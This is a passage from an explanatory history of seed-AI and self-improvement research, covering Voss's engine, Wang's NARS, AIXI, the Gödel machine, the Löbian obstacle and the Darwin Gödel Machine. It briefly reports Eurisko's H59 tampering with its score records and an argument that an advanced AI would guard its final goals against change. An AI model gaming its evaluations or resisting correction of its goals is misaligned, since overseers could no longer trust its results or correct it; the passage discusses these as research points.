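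Hall nevertheless expected a slower takeoff than Vinge had feared. Only about one percent of people become scientists or engineers, so the average person may fall just below universality. Unlimited self-improvement would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. Even with a complete theory of the mind, programmers would need years to turn it into software, and the early versions would be full of bugs. He predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but so far language models have done much better at programming than at driving trucks.

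Science, Hall's best example, is a weakly self-improving process by Yudkowsky's definition, since the scientists' brains stay the same. It shows that progress need not run out, but it is not evidence that a mind gets increasing returns from rewriting itself. Requiring a community may also cause less delay than Hall thought, because once there is one AI scientist, anyone with enough computers can copy it. Hall calculated that, if hardware kept improving at its usual rate, a human-level AI would run a thousand times faster after ten years at the same cost. It could then do a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. But identical copies would have the same biases, and Hall's community depended on its members having different ones.

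### Too complicated to understand itself

People have general intelligence but still don't know how their own brains work. An AI's design might likewise be too complicated for the AI to understand.

Yudkowsky replied that humans would have understood the AI well enough to build it. He thought it "the height of biological chauvinism" to suppose that a machine of equal intelligence could never learn to improve the same code. This argument is persuasive if "equal" means equal to the people who built it. But as Foresight Institute noted, the average human knows nothing about how an AI works. To improve itself significantly, an AI would have to outperform a large group of very clever specialists, each of whom had spent a career on one of the techniques involved.

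Yudkowsky proposed that in the early stages an AI improve one component at a time, which could avoid part of the difficulty. The AI would not need to understand the rest of its mind to tell whether a new memory search was faster. Changes to the architecture, which he expected to matter most, are harder to check because a change that helps one part can harm another.

### Diminishing returns

A program that understands itself perfectly may still use up the easy improvements. In the domino model, *k* would then fall as the work goes on. If *k* starts at 1.2 and drops by 0.1 each round, the process begins above the threshold and looks like the start of an explosion, but it stops at a total of about 8.4.

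Baum thought that finding the software for intelligence takes a great deal of computing because the problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that reliably solves large cases of NP-hard problems in a practical amount of time, so each further gain might require far more computing than the last. But Baum also thought that culture had brought major gains by letting millions or billions of powerful brains build on one another's small discoveries.

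Yudkowsky agreed that the best possible intelligence was out of reach in this sense, but thought better approximations were achievable. If they weren't, he argued, each equal step in the intelligence of human ancestors would have taken exponentially more generations than the last, and the evolutionary record shows no such pattern. He also argued that small improvements don't add up on NP-hard problems, because a change that fixes one part breaks another, so Baum's account of culture counted against Baum's position.

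Justin Corwin had pointed out to Yudkowsky that evolution may have been working near the bottom of the range, where large gains were still plentiful. In that case, the problem could become NP-hard higher up. Yudkowsky thought that an AI would move enormously beyond human intelligence before this difficulty stopped it. He may be right, but the record of evolution ends at the human level, so it can't show how much further the easy gains continue.

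A later paper, *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, suggests how gains might remain large even if each kind of improvement has diminishing returns. An AI could improve itself at around thirty sublevels, from its hardware to its main algorithm, and the gains might multiply. If it became only 20 percent better at each, the combined gain would be about 237-fold. But gains multiply only if each one improves the performance of the whole system. Doubling the speed of a component that uses a tenth of the running time reduces the total by only five percent.

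Goertzel held a milder view than Yudkowsky and expected the climb to superhuman intelligence to take years. Both thought general intelligence had to come before serious self-improvement. Goertzel's expectation is compatible even with a *k* well above 1 if each round requires months of teaching and testing, but neither man had a system on which he could measure how long a round took.

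## Two small-team designs: Adaptive A.I. and NARS

Two other contributors to the book that Goertzel and Pennachin edited did have programs running. Peter Voss, an entrepreneur, had founded Adaptive A.I. Inc. in California to build a general learning engine and sell products that used it. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, had worked on a reasoning system called NARS since his doctorate in the 1990s, and had spent part of that time at Webmind. Both men believed the essential part of a mind is small enough for a few people to write, because the mind can learn the rest. They disagreed about how far such a mind could then improve itself.

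### A core that can learn the rest

Voss had listed a software company on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange and sold it. He then spent ten years studying intelligence, according to Emerj's interview with him, *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?* In a December 2001 mailing-list message, *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, he invited possible partners, employees and investors to one-day meetings in San Diego, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. He published his theory in *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), which became his chapter in the book.

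Voss held that general intelligence needs only a few basic abilities, provided they work closely together. The system must recognise patterns, relate them to one another, learn actions, use feedback about its goals, and adjust its own settings. Programmers would write these abilities, and the system would learn everything else from exposure, exploration or a teacher. He thought language, logic and abstract thought were elaborations of these same abilities. He therefore called early work on language, robotics or formal logic "a costly sideshow" and aimed first for the learning ability of a higher primate or a young child.

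Voss's main evidence was that humans differ only slightly from other higher animals in their genes and separated from them recently. But a small genetic difference may still be hard to engineer. Chimpanzees have nearly all the abilities on his list, yet nobody has managed to teach one algebra. They lack something that teaching does not supply, and Voss had put off that part of the problem.

The engine stored each thing it sensed as a vector, a list of numbers that each measure one feature. A rolling ball's list might include numbers for its colour, size and speed, so similar things have similar lists. The engine found the stored list closest to each new one and merged the two if their difference was within a margin that it adjusted as it went. It deleted patterns that proved unimportant.

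These patterns formed a network that could grow, an idea Voss took from growing neural gas, a method in which a network adds nodes where its existing ones fit the data badly. Most neural networks of the time had a fixed layout and learned from a prepared batch of examples, but Voss wanted his to learn one experience at a time while it was acting. Links joined patterns that occurred together or in sequence, so when the system noticed one, it could recognise the others more easily. Other links led from situations to actions, and reward strengthened or weakened them.

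The engine operated in a two-dimensional virtual world, which it sensed and acted on through software "probes". One probe gave it access to its own settings, such as its learning rate. Voss saw no need for a robot, since people who are blind, deaf or severely paralysed can be highly intelligent. The prototype ran on one ordinary PC with 512 megabytes of memory and could process several complex patterns a second.

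Voss did not state his budget or the size of his staff. In April 2005, after more than three years on the prototype, the company advertised in Dienes's *Job* (2005) for a chief technical officer to hire and manage as many as 20 to 30 engineers and scientists. One employee, Justin Corwin, had argued with Yudkowsky about the limits of evolution. Lifeboat Foundation's *Justin Corwin* lists him as a programmer and "AI psychologist".

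Voss proposed three test tasks. In the first, the engine would monitor a simulated building. It would learn what was normal by looking, learn minor disturbances from a few samples, and treat anything else as an emergency. It would scan at low resolution and have to learn to look more closely when something seemed wrong. In the second, it would move a virtual eye in response to spoken commands and name at least a hundred objects, learning new names from a trainer. In the third, it would explore a maze of moving objects, find out which ones helped or hurt it, and learn tricks as a dog does.

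He acknowledged that other programs had done all these things many times. The new part, in his view, was that one engine would do them without task-specific programming. This was a fair test of his theory, since anyone watching could check whether the programmers changed the code between tasks. But he published no scores and kept some of the algorithms secret, so outsiders could not run the test themselves.

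### Why so few people tried

Voss asked why hardly anyone else was working on such a promising approach. He answered, half seriously, that four successive filters each removed 80 percent of the remaining AI researchers.

| Why researchers drop out | Share left | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| They believe in a large collection of skills, not in general intelligence. | 20% | A survey of opinions |
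| They think human-level AI is impossible or very far off. | 4% | A survey that asks for dates |
| They work on specialised projects for commercial or academic reasons. | 0.8% | Publications and grants, with interviews about motives |
| They have a poor conceptual framework. | 0.16% | Only the success or failure of rival designs |

By this calculation, only 16 of every 10,000 AI researchers were on the right track. Voss called it a caricature with more than a grain of truth. He had no data for the percentages, and the result is very sensitive to them. If each filter removed 60 percent instead, 256 researchers would remain.

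Surveys could test the claims about what researchers believe, and those beliefs can change. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying he thought so too. Two executives don't represent the field, and neither defined AGI, but industry leaders no longer treat it as a distant fantasy. The complaint about poor frameworks is much harder to check, because Voss was judging other people's theories by his own.

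### Wang's definition of intelligence

Wang started from a definition because he thought a researcher who chose the wrong one would build the wrong thing. He defined intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its environment with too little knowledge and too few resources. Such a system has limited memory and processing power, must work in real time, and must accept any information or question it can express in its language. An emergency doctor works under similar conditions. Patients arrive while she is busy with others, some have symptoms she has never seen, and she must act before she can consult every book.

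By this definition, a program that sorts a million names perfectly is not intelligent, because it already has all the knowledge and time it needs. Wang didn't mean this as a criticism. When an ordinary program and an intelligent one can both solve a problem, the ordinary one is usually better, because it guarantees the right answer.

Wang's definition separates intelligence from skill, which makes it hard to say when a project has failed. A program might adapt just as he requires and still do nothing useful. Voss defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, with more complex and novel situations requiring more of it, so his engine would have to succeed at something. Wang could reply that a newborn child also does very little, and that people should judge a learner by how it develops.

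### How NARS counts evidence

NARS stands for Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. An axiomatic system, such as school geometry, starts from statements that it never questions. NARS has no such statements about the world, and new experience can revise anything it believes. Its basic sentence joins two terms with an arrow, so "swan → white thing" means roughly that swans are white. Each sentence has a truth value made of two numbers, frequency and confidence:

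*f* = *w*⁺ / *w*  and  *c* = *w* / (*w* + *k*)

Here *w*⁺ is the amount of evidence in favour, *w* is the total amount of evidence, and *k* is a constant, normally 1, unrelated to the *k* of the domino model. Suppose NARS has seen ten swans, and eight were white. The frequency is 8/10, or 0.8, and the confidence is 10/11, or about 0.91. If it had seen 100 swans, and 80 were white, the frequency would be the same but the confidence would be about 0.99. If it had seen only one swan, and that one was white, the frequency would be 1 and the confidence 0.5.

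Confidence measures how little the next observation can affect the frequency. After an eleventh swan, the frequency will be either 9/11 or 8/11, and the difference between them, 1/11, equals 1 − *c*.

Wang did not treat frequency as an ordinary probability. One reason is that NARS counts shared properties as evidence, as well as examples. If birds and swans both have feathers, that is evidence that swans are birds. Another is that each sentence has its own body of evidence, and a system short of time can't make all its beliefs consistent whenever it learns something.

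To make a deduction, NARS combines two sentences that share a term. Suppose it has also seen nine birds on a certain lake, all of them swans, so that "lake bird → swan" has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. It can then deduce "lake bird → white thing". The rule multiplies the two frequencies to get the new frequency, and multiplies all four numbers to get the new confidence:

*f* = 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

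*c* = 0.8 × 1 × 10/11 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65

The conclusion is less certain than either premise. By the confidence formula, it carries as much weight as about 1.9 direct observations. If NARS then receives observations of three birds on the lake, all white, it adds them to the evidence from the deduction. The total becomes about 4.9, of which 4.5 is in favour, so the frequency rises to 0.92 and the confidence to 0.83.

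If none of the ten swans had been white, the rule would give the conclusion a confidence of zero. NARS would then draw no conclusion about the colour of the birds on the lake from these two sentences, although most people would expect the birds not to be white.

NARS can also generalise. From "swans are white" and "swans are birds" it can tentatively infer that birds are white, but a single inference of this kind never has a confidence above 0.5, the level given by one observation.

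NARS has thousands of sentences it could combine, so it gives each concept, task and belief a priority and picks items at random, favoring those with high priority. It draws whatever conclusion the chosen task and belief allow, adjusts the priorities, and repeats. Priorities fade over time, and when the memory is full, NARS discards the item with the lowest priority. It reports an answer as soon as it has one and replaces it if it finds a better one. It may answer the same question differently the next day, even if it has received no new information.

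In his online introduction to the field, Wang calls this strategy unified, meaning that it starts with one technique and extends it step by step. Voss combined several learning methods on one network, and Goertzel combined even more. Wang's approach avoids having to make many parts work together, but it can succeed only if a single kind of reasoning can handle sight, movement and language as well.

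### Two views of self-improvement

Voss called his engine a seed AI and expected it to improve in two phases. First it would use the abilities its programmers had written to gain knowledge and skills. Later it would understand its own design well enough to improve it deliberately. He thought an engineered mind had an advantage over a brain here, because it could read its own design documents and inspect every part of itself. He wrote that building a seed AI was "a manageable problem" because the programmers could leave out most of what made other AI projects difficult. He still expected to need very substantial resources to scale the system to human level.

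In NARS only the beliefs, tasks and priorities change, while the rules of inference and the way the system chooses its next step stay fixed. Wang called complete self-modification an illusion, because some fixed procedure must always decide how to make the changes. He also thought changing the rules was dangerous and often unnecessary, since a system can usually get the same benefit by learning new beliefs. He wrote that letting a program rewrite its source code was easy, but doing it right was hard. Eurisko's buggy attempts to rewrite its control procedure support his point. He was open to such changes later, but he wanted NARS to learn well without them first.

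Wang later made a broader case against a runaway. In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018) compared four ways in which a system's problem-solving ability might change over time. An ordinary program's ability stays flat. Most machine-learning programs improve towards a ceiling, while NARS is meant to keep improving at a steady rate without one. In a runaway, both the ability and its rate of growth would rise exponentially. Wang and his colleagues had seen no convincing evidence that anyone could build such a system.

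In the domino model, growth is steady when each improvement leads to exactly one more. NARS would also grow steadily, but through experience rather than changes to its design.

Wang and his colleagues also argued that intelligence is the rate at which a system learns, not how much it can already do. They suspected that this rate has an upper limit not much above the human level, but they had no more evidence for that limit than their opponents had for runaway growth in intelligence. Even if they were right, a machine that kept learning at a steady rate, with no limit on its total abilities, could still far surpass any person, especially if it ran on faster hardware and could run indefinitely.

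This disagreement affected what Wang thought about safety. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), he told Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, that nobody could make an AI safe by giving it the right goals at the start, because an adaptive system derives new goals from its experience, and these may conflict with the original ones. Its behaviour would depend mainly on its education, and researchers could learn how to educate it only by working with "baby AGIs". Muehlhauser replied that an advanced AI would have a reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. This assumed an AI that keeps its final goals separate from the means of reaching them, and Wang did not think an intelligent system would work that way. One reader argued that if Wang was right, and building an AI was as uncertain as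 raising a child, this was a good reason not to build one.

### Results since

Adaptive A.I. completed its first engine in 2008, and Voss used it in SmartAction, a business that handled telephone calls for companies. In Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*, he said that serving customers had "essentially halted" the company's AGI research. He had blamed this kind of commercial pressure for keeping other researchers away from AGI. In 2014 he formed a new company to resume the research, with $4 million and a 30-month plan for a second engine.

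Voss recalls in *The Secret is Out* that a prototype gave several impressive demonstrations around 2019, but his company soon went back to call centres and added many handwritten rules for language and business. He calls this stepping into the "Narrow AI Trap" with open eyes. Customers for his product, Aigo, included the florist 1-800-Flowers, according to InTechnology, an Intel podcast. Voss puts the revenue from the commercial versions at more than $100 million. Webmind never came close to this success, but the handwritten rules make it weak evidence that a small core can learn the rest.

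Voss and Jovanović (2023) wrote in *Concepts is All You Need* that there had been "little demonstrable progress" towards AGI in the twenty years since the term appeared, a judgement that covered Voss's own work too.

In late 2024 Voss returned to general intelligence with a team of 12. They removed the handwritten rules from the commercial engine, restored its vision, and began teaching it with lessons modelled on child development. About half the team design the lessons and tests. Just over a year later, Voss reported that the system had the language and reasoning of a child of three or four, after less than ten person-years of work. He gave no test scores. He thinks about 50 more people could bring it to adult level in 18 to 24 months, or 75 to 100 person-years, compared with 2,000 for Cyc.

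Voss maintains that large language models cannot become generally intelligent because they don't keep learning as they work. But one of them has done well on ARC-AGI-3, a test much like his maze, in which a program must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. The AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. It reached these scores without first passing through the animal-level stage that Voss considered the direct path. The results don't settle whether a model can permanently absorb what it learns, which is now his main requirement.

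NARS has had no commercial success on that scale, but it is no longer the work of one professor. Wang made the theory public, and other programmers have written their own versions. The most practical is OpenNARS for Applications, which Patrick Hammer and Tony Lofthouse introduced in 2020. It is written in C and designed to choose actions in real time. Wang has also extended the theory to perception. In a 2025 paper in *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, he and Kristinn Thórisson argued that NARS is neither a symbolic system nor a neural network.

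Work on NARS in 2026 has mostly made the system easier to use. *DriftScript* (2026) presents a programming language that replaces the system's dense notation, Narsese, with English keywords and catches structural mistakes before a program runs. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) describes a method for translating reasoning problems from English into Narsese, and a collection of problems for testing it. OpenNARS for Applications runs each translated problem for 20 cycles, and a problem counts as "uncertain" if the system finds no answer. The collection includes only problems for which the result matched the known answer. This ensures that the translations work, but it also removes every problem that NARS got wrong, so the collection can't show how often NARS reasons correctly.

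## AIXI and the Gödel machine

Wang defined intelligence as adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources. Marcus Hutter, another contributor to Goertzel and Pennachin's book, assumed the opposite and asked what a computer with unlimited time and memory ought to do. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he pointed out that such a computer would not make AI trivial. It could play perfect chess by trying every line of play, but it could not drive a car, because nobody had stated the problem of driving exactly enough. He defined the ideal agent mathematically and called it AIXI.

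Hutter published the first version of AIXI in April 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which gave an address in Munich. He then worked as a postdoctoral researcher under Jürgen Schmidhuber at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland. Their work was funded by an ordinary Swiss research grant for unifying the theories of prediction and decision, which Schmidhuber acknowledged in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, so they didn't need investors or donors. Schmidhuber's main contribution, the Gödel machine of 2003, was the most exact description of a seed AI anyone had yet given.

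### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle, an agent acts and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent assumes only that some computer program could generate the environment. It considers every program that fits its experience so far and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. Hutter took this preference for short programs from a theory of prediction by Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop in 1956.

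Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the rule in one line:

*aₖ* = arg max<sub>*aₖ*</sub> Σ<sub>*oₖrₖ*</sub> … max<sub>*aₘ*</sub> Σ<sub>*oₘrₘ*</sub> [*rₖ* + … + *rₘ*] Σ<sub>*q* : *U*(*q*, *a₁*…*aₘ*) = *o₁r₁*…*oₘrₘ*</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>

Here *k* is the current cycle and *m* is the last in the agent's life, while *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards. *U* is a universal computer, which can run any program. *q* is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. The sum on the right adds the weights of all programs that would respond to the agent's actions with exactly those observations and rewards. The square brackets contain the reward still to come. Each of the other sums averages over what the environment might do next, and each "max" picks the agent's best action in response. "Arg max" means the action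 that gives the highest value.

Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has seen. One is 3 bits long, so its weight is 2⁻³, or 1/8, and the other is 5 bits long, with a weight of 1/32. The agent can press a left or a right button. The left button pays 1 in both programs, while the right button pays nothing in the short program and 4 in the long one. If one cycle remains, the values are

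left: 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 1 = 5/32

right: 1/8 × 0 + 1/32 × 4 = 4/32

and the agent presses left. If two cycles remain, it should press right first, because the result reveals which program is running. In the short program it gets nothing and then switches to the left button for 1. In the long program it gets 4 twice. The value is 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 8 = 12/32. Pressing left first reveals nothing, and the best plan that begins that way is worth only 10/32. The agent experiments when an experiment is worth its cost, although the formula contains no separate rule about curiosity.

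AIXI is not a seed AI. Its rule never changes, and by Hutter's standard there is nothing in it to improve.

### Why nobody can run it

The real formula covers infinitely many programs, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce the required output. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as "limit-computable", meaning a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but nobody could tell when it had settled.

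Even this overstated AIXI's computability. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not limit-computable in general. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and a computer cannot reliably detect the tie. Another is that the usual definition of value for an agent with an unlimited lifetime assumes that the agent survives forever. They obtained a limit-computable version by changing this definition and allowing the agent to choose an action very close to the best.

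Hutter also designed AIXI*tl*, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle. Before it acts, it searches through proofs to find programs that never overestimate their own future reward. In each cycle it runs all of these and follows the one with the highest estimate. Each cycle takes about *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps. If *l* is 100 bits, about the length of twelve letters of ordinary text, 2<sup>*l*</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>.

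Later researchers replaced AIXI's set of all programs with a much smaller set of predictors and used random sampling to plan. Their program learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. Hutter thought this answered the complaint that his work was only a theory. The result showed that AIXI could inspire a working program, though these games are tiny compared with the environments AIXI is meant to handle.

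### What "optimal" means

Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that every agent has this property, including one that does nothing, because for any agent there is a computable environment that rewards its choices and punishes all others.

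*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains a stronger result, that no agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged across all computable environments, with more weight on those that have shorter programs. But a program's length depends on the language, which depends on the choice of *U*. In another language, the first program in the example might need 5 bits and the second 3. With one cycle remaining, the right button would then be worth 16/32 and the left button 5/32.

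The choice of language hardly matters for pure prediction, because a bad one causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. But an agent that acts may never recover from a bad choice, because it doesn't see what the actions it avoided would have led to. Leike and Hutter constructed a language that gives a high weight to a world in which any departure from some fixed routine leads to zero reward forever. AIXI follows the routine as long as it expects a modest reward from doing so, and therefore never discovers that other actions don't have this result.

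The same problem affects the measure of intelligence that Hutter developed with Shane Legg, whose doctorate he supervised. With a sufficiently contrived language, an agent that does nothing earns almost the highest possible score. Forcing the agent to explore more would help, but an agent that explores enough to meet the standard will also try actions it expects to be disastrous.

Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard. AIXI gave the revival an exact definition to debate, which most projects lacked. But the formula offers programmers little guidance on which shortcuts would make a mind practical to build.

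### A search that learns from its successes

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), first described in 2002, could run on an ordinary PC. It extends universal search, a method the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973. Universal search gives each possible program running time in proportion to its prior probability. If no program solves the problem, the search doubles the time limit and tries again. Universal search starts each new problem from scratch, even if it has just solved a similar one.

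OOPS stores its successful programs. For each new task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and half on new programs, which may copy or call the stored code. A program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it, which changes how the search proceeds.

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle that GPS had solved by means-ends analysis. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 discs. According to Schmidhuber, the AI planners of the time usually failed with more than 15 discs because they searched among sequences of moves. OOPS searched for a short program that would generate the moves, but after a week it could not handle more than three discs.

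Schmidhuber then gave OOPS an easier task first, hoping it would learn something about recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. The task was to write *n* ones followed by *n* twos, for every *n* up to 30. OOPS found a general solution in about a third of a day. Within another two or three days it found a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi for any number of discs, and it used this program to solve every case up to 30 discs. The whole run took four days and tested about 94 billion beginnings of programs.

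The successful program had ten instructions. The first three raised the probabilities of all the instructions in the earlier solution, and the other seven solved the puzzle. Schmidhuber calculated that raising the probabilities made the search about 1,000 times faster, and that OOPS would have needed several years without this step.

This result measured how much an earlier discovery eased a later one, which Lenat never did for Eurisko. But it covered only a single step between two tasks, and Schmidhuber had chosen the first to help with the second. He had also supplied instructions for moving discs and swapping pegs, and raised the probabilities of several other instructions by hand, all of which he reported. OOPS also could not make large jumps. He estimated that a version with the mass of the sun, computing at the physical limit, might find an additional 200-bit program within a minute,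 but that programs needing 300 additional bits would stay out of reach for centuries. Somebody would therefore have to arrange the tasks so that each was only slightly harder than the last.

### A machine that proves its changes are useful

OOPS could adjust its probabilities, but its basic rule for dividing up time was fixed. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a machine that could rewrite all its software, including the part that decides on rewrites. He named it after Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 had constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

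The Gödel machine starts with two programs written by people. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method, even a poor one. The other, the proof searcher, starts from six kinds of axiom and looks for proofs that a change to the software would be useful.

| What the axioms describe | Example |
|---|---|
| The hardware | Unless a jump is due, the pointer to the next instruction goes up by one. |
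| Rewards and costs | A certain input adds 3 to the total reward. |
| The environment | Some computable process generates the inputs. |
| Uncertainty | The usual rules of arithmetic and probability hold. |
| The starting state, including the machine's own code | Bits 7 to 9 of the memory are 010 at the start. |
| The goal | The machine should maximise its expected reward over the rest of its life. |

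Programmers have long known how to write a program that prints its own text, so code can contain a complete description of itself.

The proof searcher does not go through all possible proofs in order of length, which would take far too long. It tries short programs that write proofs, and shares out the time among them as in universal search. These programs can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording an observed fact about the machine's memory, so they can't insert a false step. Each may also propose a rewrite, a piece of code that Schmidhuber called *switchprog*. Before the machine runs it, the searcher must prove this theorem:

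*u*[*s*(*t₁*) with *switchbit* = 1, *Env*(*t₁*)] > *u*[*s*(*t₁*) with *switchbit* = 0, *Env*(*t₁*)]

*u* is the expected future reward, *s* the state of the machine, *Env* the state of the environment and *t₁* a moment in the near future. *Switchbit* is a bit that starts the rewrite when it is 1. The theorem therefore states that making the change at *t₁* has a higher expected reward than leaving the software alone. Once the searcher has proved it, the machine checks that *t₁* has not passed, waits for that moment and hands control to the new code, which may replace the proof searcher too.

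Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem addresses the concern that a machine that accepts the first improvement it finds might miss a better one. If the machine leaves its software alone, it goes on searching, so the right-hand side of the inequality already includes the value of every rewrite it might find later. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and receives a reward of 1 per step. A rewrite available now would raise this to 2 per step, for a total of 2,000. If the machine waits, it will find another rewrite after 100 steps that raises the reward to 3 per step, for a total of 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800. If the first rewrite would prevent the second, the theorem required for making it is false, and a machine with sound axioms cannot prove it, so the machine waits.

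A rewrite is "globally optimal" in this sense if making it is better than waiting for the machine's searcher to find something else, even if it isn't the best program anyone could write. If the searcher is slow, waiting gains little, so a mediocre rewrite can qualify. The theorem also doesn't estimate how many useful rewrites the machine will find or how quickly. In the domino model, it guarantees that each domino falls in the right direction, but *k* could still be close to zero.

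Yudkowsky had worried about whether a seed AI would keep its goals as it rewrote itself. A Gödel machine can change its goal only after proving the change is better according to the old goal, so it cannot simply award itself imaginary rewards. This rule protects whatever goal its makers wrote down, including a mistaken one.

### The limits of proof

Schmidhuber himself stated the Gödel machine's main limitation, which is that it must ignore any improvement it can't prove to be useful. Gödel had shown that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so this limitation would remain even with unlimited time. A real machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs are too long for it, and in some environments it may never prove anything worthwhile.

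He thought this should not worry anyone, because people could not do much either if no proof existed. But people often adopt improvements because they did well in tests. An engineer who tries a new search routine on a thousand cases and finds it faster will use it without proving that it will be faster in every future case. A Gödel machine could run such tests too, if its axioms let it prove that running them and acting on the results were worthwhile. Few people could write axioms that describe a realistic environment well enough for this.

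Schmidhuber left open which useful theorems a practical machine should start with. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on programs that design algorithms, states that a feasible implementation remained elusive until agents based on powerful language models arrived.

### The self-trust problem

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, described a further difficulty. Suppose a machine is to build a successor that acts only after proving the action safe. The first machine can't check all the successor's actions in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If both machines use the same axioms, the first must in effect prove that its own proofs can be trusted.

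A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 limits which successors the Gödel machine can approve. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a system that can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true" can already prove X. A system that could prove "if I can prove 1 = 2, then 1 = 2 is true" could therefore prove that 1 equals 2. The machine can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but if every generation does the same, each will be able to prove less than the one before.

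A Gödel machine could still justify some rewrites without assuming that everything it proves is true. For example, it could prove that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one in half the time. Replacing the proof searcher is the hardest to justify, because the value of a new searcher depends on what it will later prove and do. The optimality theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

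*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two partial solutions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Each is an infinite series of agents in which every agent could justify activating the next and none fell below a set level of proving power. The paper also suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, that might mean restricting which parts of its code it can rewrite, which would give up the feature that distinguished the Gödel machine from its predecessors.

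Another reply is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent reasons about itself, and presents two that avoid the problem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* raises the possibility of a reasoner that instead weighs arguments and revises its estimates without requiring proof. Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to such a reasoner, but nobody yet knows in detail how it would work.

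### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the self-rewriting program but dropped the proofs. They considered it impossible in practice to prove the benefit of most changes to an AI system. Even an extra tool that looks useful may confuse the language model using it. Their system instead tests each change and keeps the results.

It starts with one coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run commands and edit files. The system then repeats a cycle:

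1. It picks an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favours high scores and few offspring, but any agent has a chance.
2. The agent examines the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive and usually takes another 50 tests.

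The archive exists because a change that makes an agent worse may still lead to the best one. Twice in the best agent's lineage, a change lowered the score before later changes raised it to a new high.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks it tried, up from 20 percent at the start. SWE-bench is a collection of tasks in existing software projects. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, and had learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. A separate run used Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also tested the evolved agents with other language models and on whichever of the two benchmarks they had not evolved on.

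| Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

These transfers are good evidence that the agents had not merely adapted to one set of questions. In a more relevant comparison, the original agent made every modification, so the improver never improved. The resulting agents got better at first, but the gains soon tapered off. In this experiment, improving the improver mattered, as Yudkowsky had argued it would.

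However, the system could not retrain the language model that did all its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues left that step to future work, as it is much more expensive and now done mainly by large laboratories. The system also could not change the tests, the archive or the method of picking parents. Eurisko's H59 had raised its score by tampering with the records, which is a reason to keep the tests out of the system's reach. But if the model never changes, the agent can only find better ways to use abilities the model already has. The experiment also does not measure *k*, because a rising score on a fixed set of tasks does not show how many further improvements each improvement led to.

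### Successors

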